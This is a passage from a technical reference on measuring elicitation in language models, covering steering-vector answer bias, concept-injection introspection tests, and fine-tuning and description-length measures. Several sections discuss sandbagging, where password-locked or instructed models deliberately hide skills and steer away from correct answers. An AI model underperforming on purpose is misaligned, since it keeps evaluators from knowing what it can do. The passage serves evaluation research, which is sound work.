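Counting fixed and spoiled answers separately can also reveal that a prompt or steering vector pushed the model toward one answer. On the test where "yes" is right for 70 of 100 questions, steering a model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" fixes its answers to those 70 questions and spoils its answers to the 30 where "no" is right. A real improvement in skill should fix answers on both kinds of question and spoil few on either.

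In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether a model follows a text in its prompt when the text contradicts what the model can recall. They first found facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could recall from memory, then gave it a text contradicting each one and recorded which answer it gave. They built a vector from the difference between the model's activations when it answered from the text and when it answered from memory.

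The steering test used 137 items. Preference training, which the table includes for comparison, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Condition | Share of items on which the model followed the text |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46.7% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 45.3% |
| Steering at strength 20 | 56.9% |
| Steering at strength 30 | 58.4% |
| Steering at strength 40 | 56.2% |
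| A prompt asking the model to rely on the text | 55.5% |
| Preference training | 75.9% |

Steering recovered at most 40% of the gain from preference training, at strength 30, but that strength exceeded the study's limit for side effects. The highest strength within the limit was 20, which recovered 35%. At that strength, steering fixed 10.2% of the items and spoiled none, and scores on two general-knowledge tests hardly changed.

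The fact that the vector spoiled no items is weak evidence, because the test counted following the text as correct on every item. A vector that simply made the model rely more on any text could fix items but could not spoil any. The advice test has the same gap. Adding items with an obviously unreliable text, where the model should answer from memory, could show whether steering makes it follow those texts too.

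Still, the vector didn't push the model toward one fixed answer, because each text gave a different false fact that the model had to find and repeat. Steering seems to have changed whether the model relied on the text or its memory, both of which it could already use. Steering had little effect on the facts the model recalled without a text, which supports this interpretation.

Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the vector from the model after preference training. The share of items on which the model followed the text fell to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted random vectors of the same length. They had built the vector before this training, so the training apparently relied on a preference the original model could already express. The steered model also gave more answers that fitted neither source, which accounts for some of the drop.

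They warn that any such study has a measurement problem if it counts only the items on which the steered model gives a clear answer, because steering then changes which items are counted as well as the answers. This distorted one of their estimates by a factor of four. They avoided it by fixing the set of items before steering.

### Taking out the part that favours the answer

Since the direction of an answer word is known, an evaluator can remove it from a steering vector. If *u* is the direction that favours the answer, the remainder is

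v_rest = v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* splits each vector into a part along *u*, the direction for the first token of a tool's name, and a remainder. It tests each part at its own length and again at the length of the full vector, so that a part doesn't fail merely because it is short. If a gain disappears when the part along *u* is removed, the vector was mostly promoting the answer word. If the gain survives, the vector may still be promoting that word, because later layers could turn the remainder into a preference for it.

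In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) removed a wider range of shortcuts. They steered four open models toward more risk. In one task, the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and each further card could bring a reward or a loss. Some steering vectors came from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". Others came from comparing situations where a model tended to turn over many cards with situations where it turned over few.

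An instruction of the first kind mentions risk but also calls for a large number, so Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for shortcuts such as choosing large numbers. One came from contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards". Another came from instructions to choose large or small numbers in reply to harmless questions, such as how many copies to print. The "many cards" vector moved results on the card task by 2.9 on their scale, compared with 1.9 for the vector for the risk instruction.

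They then removed all twelve shortcuts from the steering vectors. Because some models react more strongly to *any* vector, they measured each effect in multiples of the typical effect of a random vector, and required at least 3.5 for a clear result. At the standard strength, the effect of the instruction vectors on behaviour fell from 8.1 to 1.2, and the effect of the vectors from the models' own choices fell from 65.4 to 46.3. At higher strengths too, the instruction vectors kept about an eighth of their effect, and the vectors from the models' own choices kept about 70%. The study's main estimates, which weight the vectors differently, are that 32% and 74% of the effect remained, respectively. By either method, the instruction vectors' remaining effect was too weak to count as clear.

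The shortcut made up very little of the vectors, but removing 5% of an instruction vector's length took away 59% of its effect. So low overall similarity between a steering vector and an answer direction is poor evidence that the answer direction doesn't matter.

Turning over many cards is how one takes a risk in this task, so removing the cues may also have removed part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. The vectors from the models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect when applied to a different risk task. If a vector still works after the removal, it does more than push the model toward large numbers, but this doesn't show that it contains a general taste for risk.

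Tests that ask a model to describe itself can be misleading. In the same study, vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but had no clear effect in any of 40 comparisons of behaviour. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, an instruction to produce large numbers had about as much effect as some of these descriptions.

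### A vector that improved arithmetic

A 2024 result is hard to explain as a steering vector pushing the model toward an answer. One vector raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, from 11% to 63% on arithmetic problems that asked for two sums and then their product. The prompt contained a single example that gave the answer with no working, so the model normally gave its answers without working too.

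The vector was unsupervised, meaning that nobody chose the behaviour it should produce. The method looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations *Z* at a later layer as much as possible:

maximise Σ ‖Z(θ) − Z(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

The sum runs over the words of the prompt. The idea is that most random vectors of moderate length hardly affect what the model writes, so a vector with a large effect on later layers probably acts on something the network uses. Seven of the 32 vectors found this way from one arithmetic prompt made the model write out its working. One of those seven produced the jump to 63%, which was measured on problems with other numbers.

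A constant answer can't explain the gain because any one number would be right only for the few problems with that product. The vector was the same for every problem, so it could not contain the separate answers, and the search that produced it never used a correct answer. The arithmetic therefore had to come from the model. The vector did change the model's default of answering immediately, which let the model use a skill that the prompt had hidden.

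The same method also found vectors that mainly imposed a setting. One made a larger model, Qwen-14B, treat ordinary questions as if they were about the computer game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, it explained how to tame one in the game. Its replies still depended on the question, but it gave wrong advice about taming a wolf in Minecraft, which the unsteered model could explain correctly. So a vector can bring out one ability while damaging another.

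Failing to find a skill with this method is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In a further test, the researcher trained a model to swap addition and multiplication on certain problems, and no vector revealed the behaviour.

### Recovering skills that researchers hid

Models with deliberately hidden skills give the cleanest measurements because the experimenters know what each model can do. In an earlier benchmark, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover such skills but steering failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a more targeted change to the activations matched fine-tuning on password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the earlier failure may have come from the kind of steering used.

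*Activation Flow* (2026) measured how much accuracy could be recovered in six models that hid their ability to answer four-option science questions. Changing the activations using 40 correct answers raised average accuracy from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the models scored 92% when they weren't hiding their ability.

The starting score of 5% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the models must have used what they knew to avoid the right answers. Any disturbance that made them guess at random would have added 20 points. Guessing can't explain the other 60 points of the gain, and always choosing the same letter would also score only about 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters.

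Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, changed the models in another way. They switched off selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words, in four models instructed to do badly on a test. In all 16 comparisons, switching off the selected heads recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. When the models were instructed to answer honestly, the same change lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

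## Do steered models detect injected concepts, or only say yes more often?

Concept injection tests whether a model can report on its own activations. A researcher steers the model with a vector that represents one concept, such as bread, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The researcher knows which trials contain an injection, so they can score each answer. But "yes" is the right answer on every trial with an injection, so a vector that only made the model say "yes" more often would look like detection.

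### Lindsey's test

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models with vectors for 50 words. To make the vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

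Another model graded the replies. To succeed, the tested model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and it had to name the right concept. A steered model tends to start talking about the concept, so without the rule about order it could infer from its own reply that something was wrong.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models, which Anthropic offers to customers, made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. If their true rate of false claims were 3%, that result would still occur about one time in twenty.

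To check for a bias toward "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no". "Yes" answers did not become more common. The model might also have claimed detection only as a way to mention the concept, so he tried a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1's detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

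These controls make a strong general push toward "yes" unlikely, but a moderate one wouldn't show up on easy questions. Suppose a vector adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. It would raise a model's chance of saying that people can breathe underwater from one in a million to about one in 7,000, which is still too rare for an ordinary experiment to detect. But it would raise a 1% chance of answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts to 60%.

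### The case for a hidden skill

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, ran the test on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At the best setting, the model detected about 38% of injections, with no false positives. They argue that it could detect injections much better than its ordinary answers suggest.

Their first piece of evidence comes from removing the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%, at a lower steering strength than before. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

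In five models from different developers, removing the refusal direction widened the gap between detections and false positives by 15 to 58 points at each model's best setting. Removing a random direction mostly did not widen it. Training on replies that affirmed having internal states also tended to raise detection while keeping false positives near zero. Training on emotional replies raised detections and false positives together, as a bias toward "yes" would.

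The second piece of evidence comes from a trained bias vector, a steering vector that stays on in every trial, with or without an injection. Macar and colleagues trained it on 8,000 examples, half with an injection, covering 400 concepts, and tested it on 100 other concepts. The model detected injections about 75 points more often, and both detected the injection and correctly named the concept 55 points more often, with no false positives.

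This vector was the same in every trial, so the model could only tell the trials apart by using the injection itself. The detection rate rose by 75 points, so it must be at least 75%. Even if the true false-positive rate was 0.5%, the sensitivity, d′, would be at least 3.2.

It is less clear whether the bias vector elicited this skill or taught part of it. The researchers concluded that the vector mostly made the model more willing to report what it already detected, because the same layers remained the most sensitive to injection. But the vector was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, and a vector added before the last layer can change how later layers process an injection as well as how readily the model says "yes".

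The skill also seems to depend on post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its d′ was about zero. In OLMo, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability to distinguish these trials first appeared after preference training. Training on only the better reply in each preference pair did not produce it. A skill can therefore be latent in a chatbot without having been latent in its base model.

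### A default "no" that an injection switches off

Macar and colleagues also traced how an injection changes the answer. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate parts of the model and break its computation into simpler features. In the layers just after the injection, they found hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which becomes more active as the model is pushed further in a particular direction. These carriers suppress later-layer features called "gates", which promote the answer "No". The gates are most active when nothing is injected, and a strong push in either direction suppresses them.

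Resetting the gates to their normal activity on injected trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected trials into clean ones made the model falsely report an injection up to 25% of the time. Changing the features that most directly promoted "Yes" had almost no effect.

The researchers tested the difference between two concept vectors in both directions. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both directions caused detection 23% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs it usually missed. This is evidence against the simplest bias explanation, in which some concept vectors happen to point toward "yes". If that were the only cause, a vector and its exact opposite could not both cause detection, because one would push toward "yes" and the other toward "no".

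However, a mechanism that switches off a default "no" could also produce false "yes" answers to other questions. Many of the gates respond to text in or just before negative answers in general, so it matters whether an injection reduces their activity only when the question is about injected thoughts.

### Calculating d′ for the refusal result

Removing the refusal direction raised both hits and false alarms, so the extra hits could come from greater sensitivity, a lower cut-off for saying "yes", or both. The d′ and c values below are this reference's own calculations from the published rates.

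After the removal, the hit rate of 63.8% and false-alarm rate of 7.3% give a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion, c, of 0.55. The values of d′ and c before the removal depend on the log-linear correction for zero false alarms, and therefore on the number of clean trials.

| Assumed starting false-alarm rate | Clean trials for which the correction gives this rate | Starting d′ | Change in d′ | Starting c | Change in c |
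|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.09 | +0.72 | 1.78 | −1.23 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 1.34 | +0.47 | 1.91 | −1.36 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1.85 | −0.05 | 2.16 | −1.61 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 2.48 | −0.67 | 2.48 | −1.93 |

The criterion falls substantially in every row, so the model became more willing to say "yes". Whether its sensitivity also improved depends on the assumed starting false-alarm rate. At 0.5%, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, but below about 0.12% it does not rise. A true rate of 0.12% means one false alarm in about 850 clean trials, which a test could easily miss.

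A lower cut-off alone could therefore explain the 53-point gain. That would still count as elicitation, because the model would already have had a d′ of 1.8, hidden by its high cut-off for saying "yes". But the gain doesn't show that removing refusals made the model better at telling injected trials from clean ones.

The false positive rate of zero also depends on the prompt. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found no false positives in that range. When they labelled a trial "Trial 30", the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

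### False "yes" answers under steering

The usual false-positive rate comes from trials without a steering vector, so it can't measure false answers that the vector itself causes. Lindsey tested for such answers only with easy questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions much closer to the original one.

They tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Like Lindsey, they found that injection rarely changed answers to simple factual questions.

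They then showed the steered model a conversation between a researcher and another model and asked whether the other model had received an injected thought. The conversation contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the steered model said "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself, so "yes" answers at those layers are poor evidence that it was detecting its own state.

At other layers, the model said "yes" much more often about itself. But even at one of the best settings, steered Qwen said "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had made it feel hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without steering, it always answered "no" to the cow question.

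The estimated sensitivity depends heavily on whether these answers count as false alarms. At the same layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections on average across steering strengths. With an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5% on clean trials, that gives a d′ of about 2.7. Replacing that rate with the 16% from the cow question gives about 1.1, and the 29% from the hands question gives about 0.65. These comparisons are rough, because the questions differ and the two false-answer rates come from a single strength. Still, much of the apparent sensitivity on the standard test may come from the vector making the model agree with strange claims.

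*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with harder factual questions in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model built for programming. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy questions, but by up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The change reached 39 points when the question was about injection, but under several prompts it was larger for the harder factual questions.

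Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it was. At the layers where answers about the model itself stood out, models reported detecting an injection more often than they made any one false claim.

They have also withdrawn a stronger claim from an earlier version of their paper, that the difference between the model's answers about itself and about another model was evidence of "direct access" to its internal state. They later noticed that the questions about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself with a similarly long prompt, it reported few injections at early layers too. With a short prompt about another model, false "yes" answers became far more common, though often still less common than "yes" answers about the model itself.

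### An injection or just something unusual?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests whether models specifically detect changes to their activations. It adds a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which uses an ordinary instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" and no steering vector. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they often reported injections in the gaslight trials too.

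That mistake is partly understandable, because the model had only two options, an injected thought or no disturbance. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third, manipulation through the prompt. Llama still did little better than chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no disturbance. Gemma 3 27B did fairly well with two options but failed with three. The researchers conclude that success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

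Researchers disagree about whether that counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such. An alarm triggered by unusually large activations would detect many injections without that kind of self-monitoring. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't simply translate it into words. Both definitions allow that a model can notice a disturbance. Judging by the three-option test, though, a "yes" doesn't show that the model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

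Some other evidence for self-knowledge has a simpler explanation. Ji-An and colleagues had earlier sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and found that it could predict the group of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input words, as represented before the model's first layer, and the classifier did as well as the model. When they based the groups on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common group. The model could therefore have done the original task from the text, without access to its own activations.

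### Signals that a yes-or-no answer can hide

A model that gives the same answer on every trial may still carry information about injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered their model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. The model had not written any steered text that might reveal the injection, so any detection had to rely on traces the vector left in the model's stored computations.

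With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% on clean trials and 0.3% on injected ones. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection raised these to 0.8% and 39.9%. If we treat the clean-trial probabilities as false-alarm rates and the injected-trial probabilities as hit rates, d′ rises from 0.13 to 2.15. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so no rates of zero needed correcting.

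The document may have revealed a signal that was already there. The logit lens, which translates a layer's activity directly into words, showed that the injection strongly favoured "yes" in late layers, but the last few layers weakened this before the model answered. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, where 50% is chance. A prompt that brings out the skill in one model can therefore hide or reverse it in another.

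Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result. He made changes such as blanking, rescaling or replacing activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The largest experiment covered two of the models and included 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials. The AUC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

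One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, always said that nothing had changed, even when the experimenter had altered its activations, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on unaltered ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. That is a d′ of only about 0.5, and Ferrara chose this result as the largest of eight without correcting for multiple comparisons. Confidence might also fall because the alteration disrupted the model, without the model detecting the change.

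A linear probe on the activations could tell altered trials from unaltered ones with 96% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, so the information was present in both models. After fine-tuning on 800 examples, Qwen2.5-7B classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test trials correctly. Because it made no errors, the reported d′ of 5.15 mostly reflects the number of trials. The result shows that a model can learn to report such changes, but Qwen may not have been able to do so before the training.

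### Asking where the injection was

A bias toward "yes" can't help a model locate an injection. Zou and colleagues gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and they scored only the first word of its answer. A model that always claimed an injection and guessed the label would be right on about 10% of the injected trials.

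| Model | Correct position on injected trials | Correct "none" on clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Replacing one of the ten words with the concept's name, without an injection, did not produce comparable accuracy, so the concept's meaning alone can't explain the result. Injecting random vectors of the same length produced accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain it either.

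Deciding whether there was an injection and locating it seem to be partly separate abilities. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly said "none" on only 13% of clean trials, but it still found the right position on 36% of injected ones. Zou and colleagues traced the two decisions to different attention heads. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it chose. When they redirected the router heads' attention to another word, the model most often reported that word's position.

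The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts it located most accurately, so the scores don't represent performance on a typical concept. But they used different words for the final test, and selecting easy concepts can't explain how a model picked the correct position out of ten.

Model size is a poor explanation for Ferrara's null result, since Zou and colleagues succeeded with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The type of intervention is a more likely reason, because Ferrara's interventions did not represent a concept, and random vectors also failed in the position test. The wording of the question may also have mattered.

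The evidence suggests that some models have a limited, partly hidden ability to *detect* an injected concept vector. A bias toward "yes" can't explain how they find the injection's position. But rates of "yes" answers overstate this ability, and the models tested with three options could not reliably tell an injection from a manipulative prompt.

### Naming the concept

A correct name for the injected concept is harder to interpret than a correct "yes", because the vector itself makes the model more likely to say the word. A model steered toward bread may claim an injection for some other reason, then say "bread" because steering has made it the most likely word. Lindsey makes this point about a simpler version of his test, in which he asked only what the model was thinking about. His main test required the model to claim detection before naming the concept, but this doesn't show that the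 name came from the detection.

Wrong guesses show what a model says when the injected vector doesn't determine its answer. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "river" for "ocean", although the grader would have hidden some of these by counting close associates as correct. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words.

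For Qwen, "apple" looks like a default answer. When Lederman and Mahowald asked it to "Name a word" without steering, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama almost never answered that request with "apple", so its preference for "apple" must have another cause. Lindsey also found that, on trials with no injection, "apple" was among the most common false guesses of a Claude variant trained to avoid refusals.

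The timing of the answers also suggests that the models often arrive at a yes answer before they arrive at a name for the concept. Qwen's wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names appeared later, after 15 to 43 words on average depending on the layer, possibly because the vector takes longer to override the default guess. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word, such as "Bread". This improved naming more than detection at every layer.

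They also tried stopping the steering before the model began its reply. At later layers, the model then mentioned the right concept much less often, but its detection rate changed little, which fits their view that continued steering supplies the name. At layers 20 to 40, which include those where detection was most convincing, stopping the steering made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. Traces of the vector from the prompt were enough to produce those mentions, but this doesn't show whether the model recognised the concept or was just more inclined to say it.

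The results for Gemma also suggest that detection and naming are different abilities. Of the injections it detected, Gemma named 43% correctly before the refusal direction was removed and 38% afterwards. It therefore gave many more correct names after the removal mainly because it claimed to detect many more injections.

The best evidence that models can name an injected concept comes from a multiple-choice test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, removed the vector, and asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list. Under the best of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the 3.17 that perfect identification would carry. Signals in a late layer pointed to "programming" almost every time it was the right answer, but never to "cats" or "bread". The model had to answer with a number, so the vector could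 not simply make it say the concept's name, but it could draw the model's attention to the matching item on the list. For this reason, Lederman and Mahowald object that the test doesn't separate recognising an injection from being more inclined to choose the concept.

A fairer comparison would give the same steered model the same list and ask it to pick any item. If it chose the injected concept as often as it did when asked what the researcher had injected, the vector's effect on the answer would explain the correct names. If it chose the concept more often when asked about the injection, that would be evidence of recognition. Until someone makes that comparison, correct names show that information about the concept affects the answer, but not that the model has identified an injected thought.

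## When fine-tuning raises a score, was the skill already there?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or bring out one it already had, and accuracy alone can't show which happened. For example, two models could both score 25% on a four-option chemistry test, one because it can't do chemistry and answers at random, and the other because it always answers A, even though it can do a good deal of chemistry. If both score 70% after training on the same 500 questions, the scores don't show that the first model learned chemistry while the second only stopped always answering A.

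### Models with a hidden skill that researchers can measure

A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a password, and about as badly as a much weaker model when it doesn't. Researchers can measure the hidden skill by supplying the password, then see how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned such models on correct answers in four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. With enough demonstrations, the models came close to their scores with the password on every task except explaining mistakes. Reinforcement learning had produced the hidden skill for that task, and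 training on reference explanations probably couldn't match it.

Some of the results are hard to explain as fine-tuning teaching a new skill. Training on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked as much as training on 512 from the whole task. In mathematics, for example, training on one category of problems unlocked the others, although a few hundred problems of one kind are unlikely to teach much about the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues also used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The trained models did better than Llama 7B, which they couldn't have done by copying it faithfully. They still scored lower than they did with the password, so an evaluator who fine-tunes on a weaker model's answers may underestimate a hidden skill.

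The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how the skill became hidden. In a toy task, small models password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Skills hidden for other reasons may need even more, because Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained their models to do the tasks well with the password, which may have made those skills unusually easy to unlock.

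In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tested password-locked models and a new type of model that was harder to unlock. Prompting unlocked both types on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning unlocked the harder type. Combining methods often helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't write a given kind of program.

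*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that fine-tuning sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding a skill.

### Why letters took more examples than programs

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU took more demonstrations because its single-letter answers are less informative and easier to memorise than whole written answers. A rough calculation supports this. The correct letter carries 2 bits of information for a model with no preference among four options. If a program has 300 tokens at half a bit each, it carries 150 bits, as much as 75 letters.

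Information can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a learner only has to decide whether the demonstrator knows the answers or is guessing. A guesser would get five four-option questions right about once in a thousand attempts, so five correct letters would almost be enough to decide. But fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the training answers more likely, without directly comparing these two possibilities. It can do that by memorising the five letters or, if three of them are B, by favouring B. With a few hundred examples and a balanced mix of letters, favouring B no longer helps.

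A single program also teaches a format, because it shows that the reply should be code and roughly how long. But a format alone won't solve a new programming problem, and one program can't teach a model to program. So if one demonstration makes a model solve many new problems, most of the skill must have been there already. This argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where a change in answer habits can raise a score. In a password-locked model, the score with the password shows that the skill exists. An ordinary model has no password, so an evaluator needs other evidence, such as how much information the training supplied.

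### Counting the information that training supplies

Excess description length, or EDL, measures how much a model learns from its training answers that helps it with new questions. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. If the model gives an answer probability *p*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%.

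After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way. If the model is learning, later answers cost less. The total cost of *n* answers is the description length:

MDL = Σ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on only the earlier answers. Alice therefore encodes each answer before the model learns from it.

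Part of this cost would remain even with the finished model, because it still isn't certain of every answer. Its average cost on new questions is the final test loss, L_test, so *n* new answers would cost *n* × L_test. Subtracting that gives

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test).

The second form adds up how much worse the model was at each step than at the end of training. Only the first pass through the data counts, because Bob already has the answers by the second pass. Memorising the training answers doesn't raise EDL unless it also improves predictions on new questions.

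The table shows an invented case with eight yes/no questions. Both models start at even odds and end up giving the correct answer a 90% probability.

| | Model with a latent skill | Model without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct answer before training on it | 0.5, then 0.9 seven times | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Cost of the eight training answers | 2.06 bits | 5.46 bits |
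| Cost of eight new answers after training | 1.22 bits | 1.22 bits |
| EDL | 0.85 bits | 4.25 bits |

The model without the skill needed five times as much information to reach the same result. This comparison is fair only if both models were trained with the same procedure. With a very low learning rate, even the model with the latent skill might stay near 50% for all eight questions and seem to need more information than it did.

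Donoway and colleagues also use how EDL changes with training set size to distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, the average EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because the model learns most of what it needs from the first few examples. In teaching, the average can rise first. In one of their toy models, the task consists of separate ideas, and the model must see each one once. Early on, the model still fails most test questions, so little of what it has seen helps it overall. The average peaks when the number of examples reaches about 1.8 times the number of ideas, or around 180 examples for 100 ideas, and then falls.

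### Results from real models

*Bits That Count*, an experimental study of EDL, reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. Often, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

Donoway and colleagues report some figures from their companion experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories. The most convincing result comes from an intervention in which they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then trained it on the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed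 from teaching to elicitation. As with password-locked models, the researchers knew the model had the skill because they had trained it in themselves.

If training has to change only a few parameters, that is another possible sign of elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That is a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters. But a preference for "yes" can require even fewer, since changing a single number at the model's output can shift the criterion on every yes/no question. Needing few parameters is therefore evidence that training didn't teach a complex skill, but it isn't evidence against a learned bias.

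### What a learned bias looks like in bits

EDL has a similar problem with bias. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is zero if training and test answers are random, with every option equally likely. With four options, each training answer takes 2 bits to encode, and so does each new answer after training, because training doesn't help predict it. A clearly positive EDL therefore means the model learned something that applies to new questions.

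But that something can be a bias. The result of zero assumes that the options are equally common and that the model starts without a strong preference among them. Take the test on which "yes" is right for 70 of 100 questions, and scramble the answers so that the questions say nothing about them. A model that starts by giving "yes" a probability of 10% pays an average of

0.7 × 3.32 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 2.37 bits

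for each answer. Once it has learned to give "yes" a probability of 70%, it pays 0.88 bits. Each answer it sees before making that change therefore adds about 1.49 bits to the EDL. If the change happens all at once after ten examples, the total is about 15 bits.

If the model always picks its more probable answer, its accuracy on the original test rises from 30% to 70%, a 40-point gain from 15 bits. It does this without using the questions. Further examples add nothing on average, so the EDL per example falls as the training set grows. A learned bias can therefore produce a large gain from little information, with diminishing returns, just as elicitation can.

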